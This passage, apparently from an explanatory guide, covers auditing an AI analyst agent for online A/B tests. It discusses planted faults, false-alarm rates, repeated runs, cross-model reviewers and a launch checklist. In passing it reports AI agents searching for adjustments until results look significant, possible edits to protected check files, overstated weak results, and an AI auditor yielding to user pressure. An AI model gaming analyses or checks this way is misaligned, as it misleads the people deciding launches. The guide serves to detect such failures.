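- A changed split. Suppose 6% of users buy something in the first half of the test and 4% in the second. The shop keeps only one in nine treatment users from the first half and records the change of split in the test's settings. The pooled rates are then 5.0% for control and 4.2% for treatment, although the page had no effect.

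Each fault has to affect the two groups unequally because, as Microsoft explains, online metrics rely on any remaining data problems being equally common in both. A person with the same access as the agent should also be able to find the fault, or the test would only measure luck.

Later audits can add other faults. *PlanAlyzer* (Tosch, Bakshy and colleagues, 2019) describes errors in the programs that assign users to groups, such as a probability set to zero by mistake. The shop could imitate this last error by removing every treatment user from one country.

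The agent should get credit only if it identifies the fault and withholds its recommendation. A vague warning such as "There may be data quality issues" should not count, because it would fit any experiment. Code can grade most answers if the agent has to fill in separate fields for the p-value, the recommendation and the type of fault. To test Meta's agent, Daley and colleagues use a language model to compare each response with an expert's answer, along with exact checks for values that a correct response must or must not contain.

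An agent that objects to every experiment would catch all 60 faults, so the shop has to mix in sound experiments without telling the agent which are which. The 300 runs with no effect or a planted effect are the sound ones. If the agent objects to none of them, its false alarm rate is probably below 1%.

Even a moderate false alarm rate can make objections useless, because most real experiments are sound. Luo and colleagues tested their AI reviewer on research projects, half of which had a flaw. Given the logs and code, it caught 78% of the flawed projects but also flagged 30% of the sound ones. Because half the projects were flawed, 72% of its objections were right. A company might run 1,000 experiments a year, 60 of them with a serious fault, which is about the rate of sample ratio mismatches at Microsoft. The same reviewer would catch 47 of them and raise 282 false alarms, so only one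 objection in seven would be right, and people would soon stop reading the objections.

### How many runs are enough

An agent with a 5% false positive rate will have between 4 and 16 false positives in 200 runs (2% to 8%) about 97% of the time. The agents that searched for an adjustment in *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents* had a rate of 11%, and a 200-run audit would catch such an agent about nine times in ten. But an agent with a rate of 7.5% would exceed 16 false positives only about a third of the time, and catching it nine times in ten would take about 1,000 runs.

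An agent can also get a perfect score on the planted faults by luck. One that misses 5% of faults still has a 0.95⁶⁰ = 4.6% chance of catching all 60. As a rule of thumb, after n runs without a mistake, the true error rate could still be as high as 3/n, which is 5% for 60 runs. But the shop planted only 20 faults of each type, so the agent could be missing up to about 14% of the cases with lost users. To lower that limit to 5% for each type, the shop would need to plant 60 faults of each type, or 180 in total.

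Running the analyst once on each of ten datasets gives much more information than running it ten times on one, because repeated runs usually agree. When Liu ran each of the three commercial agents three times on the same data, all three runs reached the same conclusion in 70% to 85% of cases.

Repeated runs show how consistent an agent is. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, five to ten runs were enough to classify the agent's answers on 8 of 11 datasets, but the most borderline dataset took about 100. A single run on a borderline experiment therefore shows little about what the agent would usually conclude.

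A set of test cases can also be unusually hard by chance. A standard test found a signal in 8% of Liu's datasets that had none, rather than the expected 5%, because they happened to contain many misleading patterns. The agents' first-round rates of 16% to 44% were still far above 8%, so the difficulty of the datasets alone doesn't explain them. The shop should always compare its agent with ordinary code on the same data.

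### Other models as reviewers

A second model can review the first one's work. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 50 bioinformatics tasks that other researchers use to evaluate AI. Experts had corrected 24 separate issues in 17 of the tasks. Five models looked for faults in the original versions. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, exactly matched 13 of the 24 issues, and the five together matched 20.

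A majority vote would have lost most of this gain, because only 11 issues had an exact match from at least three models, fewer than the best model found alone. A person should therefore check an issue even if only one reviewer raises it.

The models tended to miss the same issues. If their misses had been independent, all five would have missed about one issue. They all missed four, although at least one model noticed part of the problem in three of these. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, and here they all read the same files, so five approvals are much weaker evidence than five independent ones would be. Human experts miss problems too. In one task, the reference solution dropped two samples that the instructions never mentioned, and all five models objected, but the experts had not.

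Reviewers need to see the code and logs, not just a summary. On a second set of tasks, Tu and colleagues gave the models the full programs that other agents had written, and GPT-5.4 matched 10 of 12 known defects, up from 7. On the bioinformatics tasks, the models got only short summaries of the agents' work. Two models improved, two got worse, and the five together matched 21 issues, up from 20. Logs and code helped Luo and colleagues' reviewer most in detecting leaked test data, where its accuracy rose from 46% to 80%.

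Asking a reviewer how confident it is doesn't replace these tests. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, a second agent read each analysis and estimated how often repeating the analysis would give a more positive answer. Its estimates correlated only weakly with the actual frequency (0.34 on real data and 0.18 on shuffled data).

The shop should test its reviewers on the same 360 runs as the analyst. It should also include sessions in which a user pressed for a particular result, because the AI auditor in Bertran and colleagues' study passed 43% of the analyses produced under the heaviest pressure.

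### The order of checks for one launch

An agent that passes the audit will still make mistakes, so each launch needs its own checks. The order matters because people and agents examine data less critically once they have seen a result they like. For the checkout test, it could be:

1. Fix the plan. The platform stores it before the test starts.
2. Test the data. Code checks the group sizes, looks for duplicated orders and searches the settings for changes to the split. Nobody sees any purchase data until the experiment passes.
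3. Compute the result. A fixed program carries out the plan. The agent can run it but not edit it. In Shin's forecasting searches, the researcher could detect any change to a protected file automatically and count that attempt as a failure.
4. Recompute it independently. A second analyst, such as an agent built on another company's model, gets the plan and the raw logs but not the first program or its answer. If the two results differ by more than rounding, the launch waits until someone finds out why.
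5. Apply the written rule. Code, not the agent, turns the result into a verdict.
6. Get a person's approval. The approver sees the plan, the data checks, both computations and every objection from the reviewers.

The fourth step catches errors that the data checks miss, such as a program that counts canceled orders when the plan excludes them. It works only if the second analyst starts from the logs. If the second analyst starts from a table that the first program produced, both results will include the same canceled orders, and comparing them won't reveal the error. The person who resolves a disagreement should compare the two programs without knowing which gives the better result for the new page.

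The analyst agent can still draft the plan, look for the cause of a failed data check, run the recomputation and explain the result to the team. The audit helps the shop decide which of these jobs to give it. For example, if an agent reliably finds planted faults but exaggerates weak results, the shop could have it investigate failed checks and use a template for the summary.

### Costs, false alarms and updates

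Running the models probably costs less than preparing the test cases. Tu and colleagues' five models reviewed all 50 tasks in under 12 minutes for less than $15. An agent that queries data and writes code will cost more per run, but even at $2 each, 360 runs would cost $720. Preparing realistic test cases takes skilled people much longer, though the shop can reuse the programs that shuffle labels and plant effects.

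The five models produced 383 findings on the 50 tasks, and 272 of them didn't match a known issue. A person needed less than an hour to go through those 272, but in an A/B test each plausible objection could delay a launch while someone investigates it. Automatic data checks also raise false alarms. eBay checks hundreds of experiments a day for faulty assignment, and *Ensure A/B Test Quality at Scale with Automated Randomization Validation* (2022) describes how the company adopted sequential tests to avoid flooding the experiments' owners with false alerts.

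An audit applies only to the agent as it was when tested. A new model, skill, tool or system prompt can change its error rates, and a vendor may change the model behind a name without notice. Because of this, Liu reran Sol and Terra without the 5% rule. Sol's false positive rate had moved from 16% to 20% and Terra's from 44% to 41%, differences small enough to be chance.

The shop should repeat the full audit after every change it knows about and run a smaller set of cases every day to detect any it missed. Daley and colleagues run daily cases on Meta's agent with simulated tools that always return the same data, so any drop in accuracy must come from a change to the agent.

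Repeated audits create a multiple-comparisons problem. An agent with a false positive rate of 11% has about a 10% chance of passing the 200-run test. If engineers adjust the prompt and retest the agent until it passes, it has about a 41% chance of passing within five attempts, even if the adjustments do nothing. They should develop the agent on one set of cases and run the final audit on another set that neither they nor the agent has seen. The shop should also record every attempt.

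### Problems the audit can't reveal

The audit can't show whether the team chose a good metric. Suppose the shop judges its checkout page by clicks, and a confusing page makes people click more. The agent could handle every A/A test, planted effect and planted fault correctly and still recommend the confusing page, because the audit uses the shop's metric and counts a planted rise in clicks as a real improvement.

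It also cannot reveal effects that appear after the test ends. The old experiments lasted a few weeks, and the shop can plant effects only in the days they cover. If a new page wins more orders now but leads customers to leave after three months, a sound analysis of a ten-day test will favor the new page. A holdout group could later detect the loss.

Finally, the shop can plant only the faults it has thought of. If its logging system never records purchases from one type of phone, the agent, the reviewers and the second analyst will all work from the same incomplete data. When the shop discovers a fault like this in a real experiment, it should add the fault to the next audit, along with whatever data the agent would need to find it.
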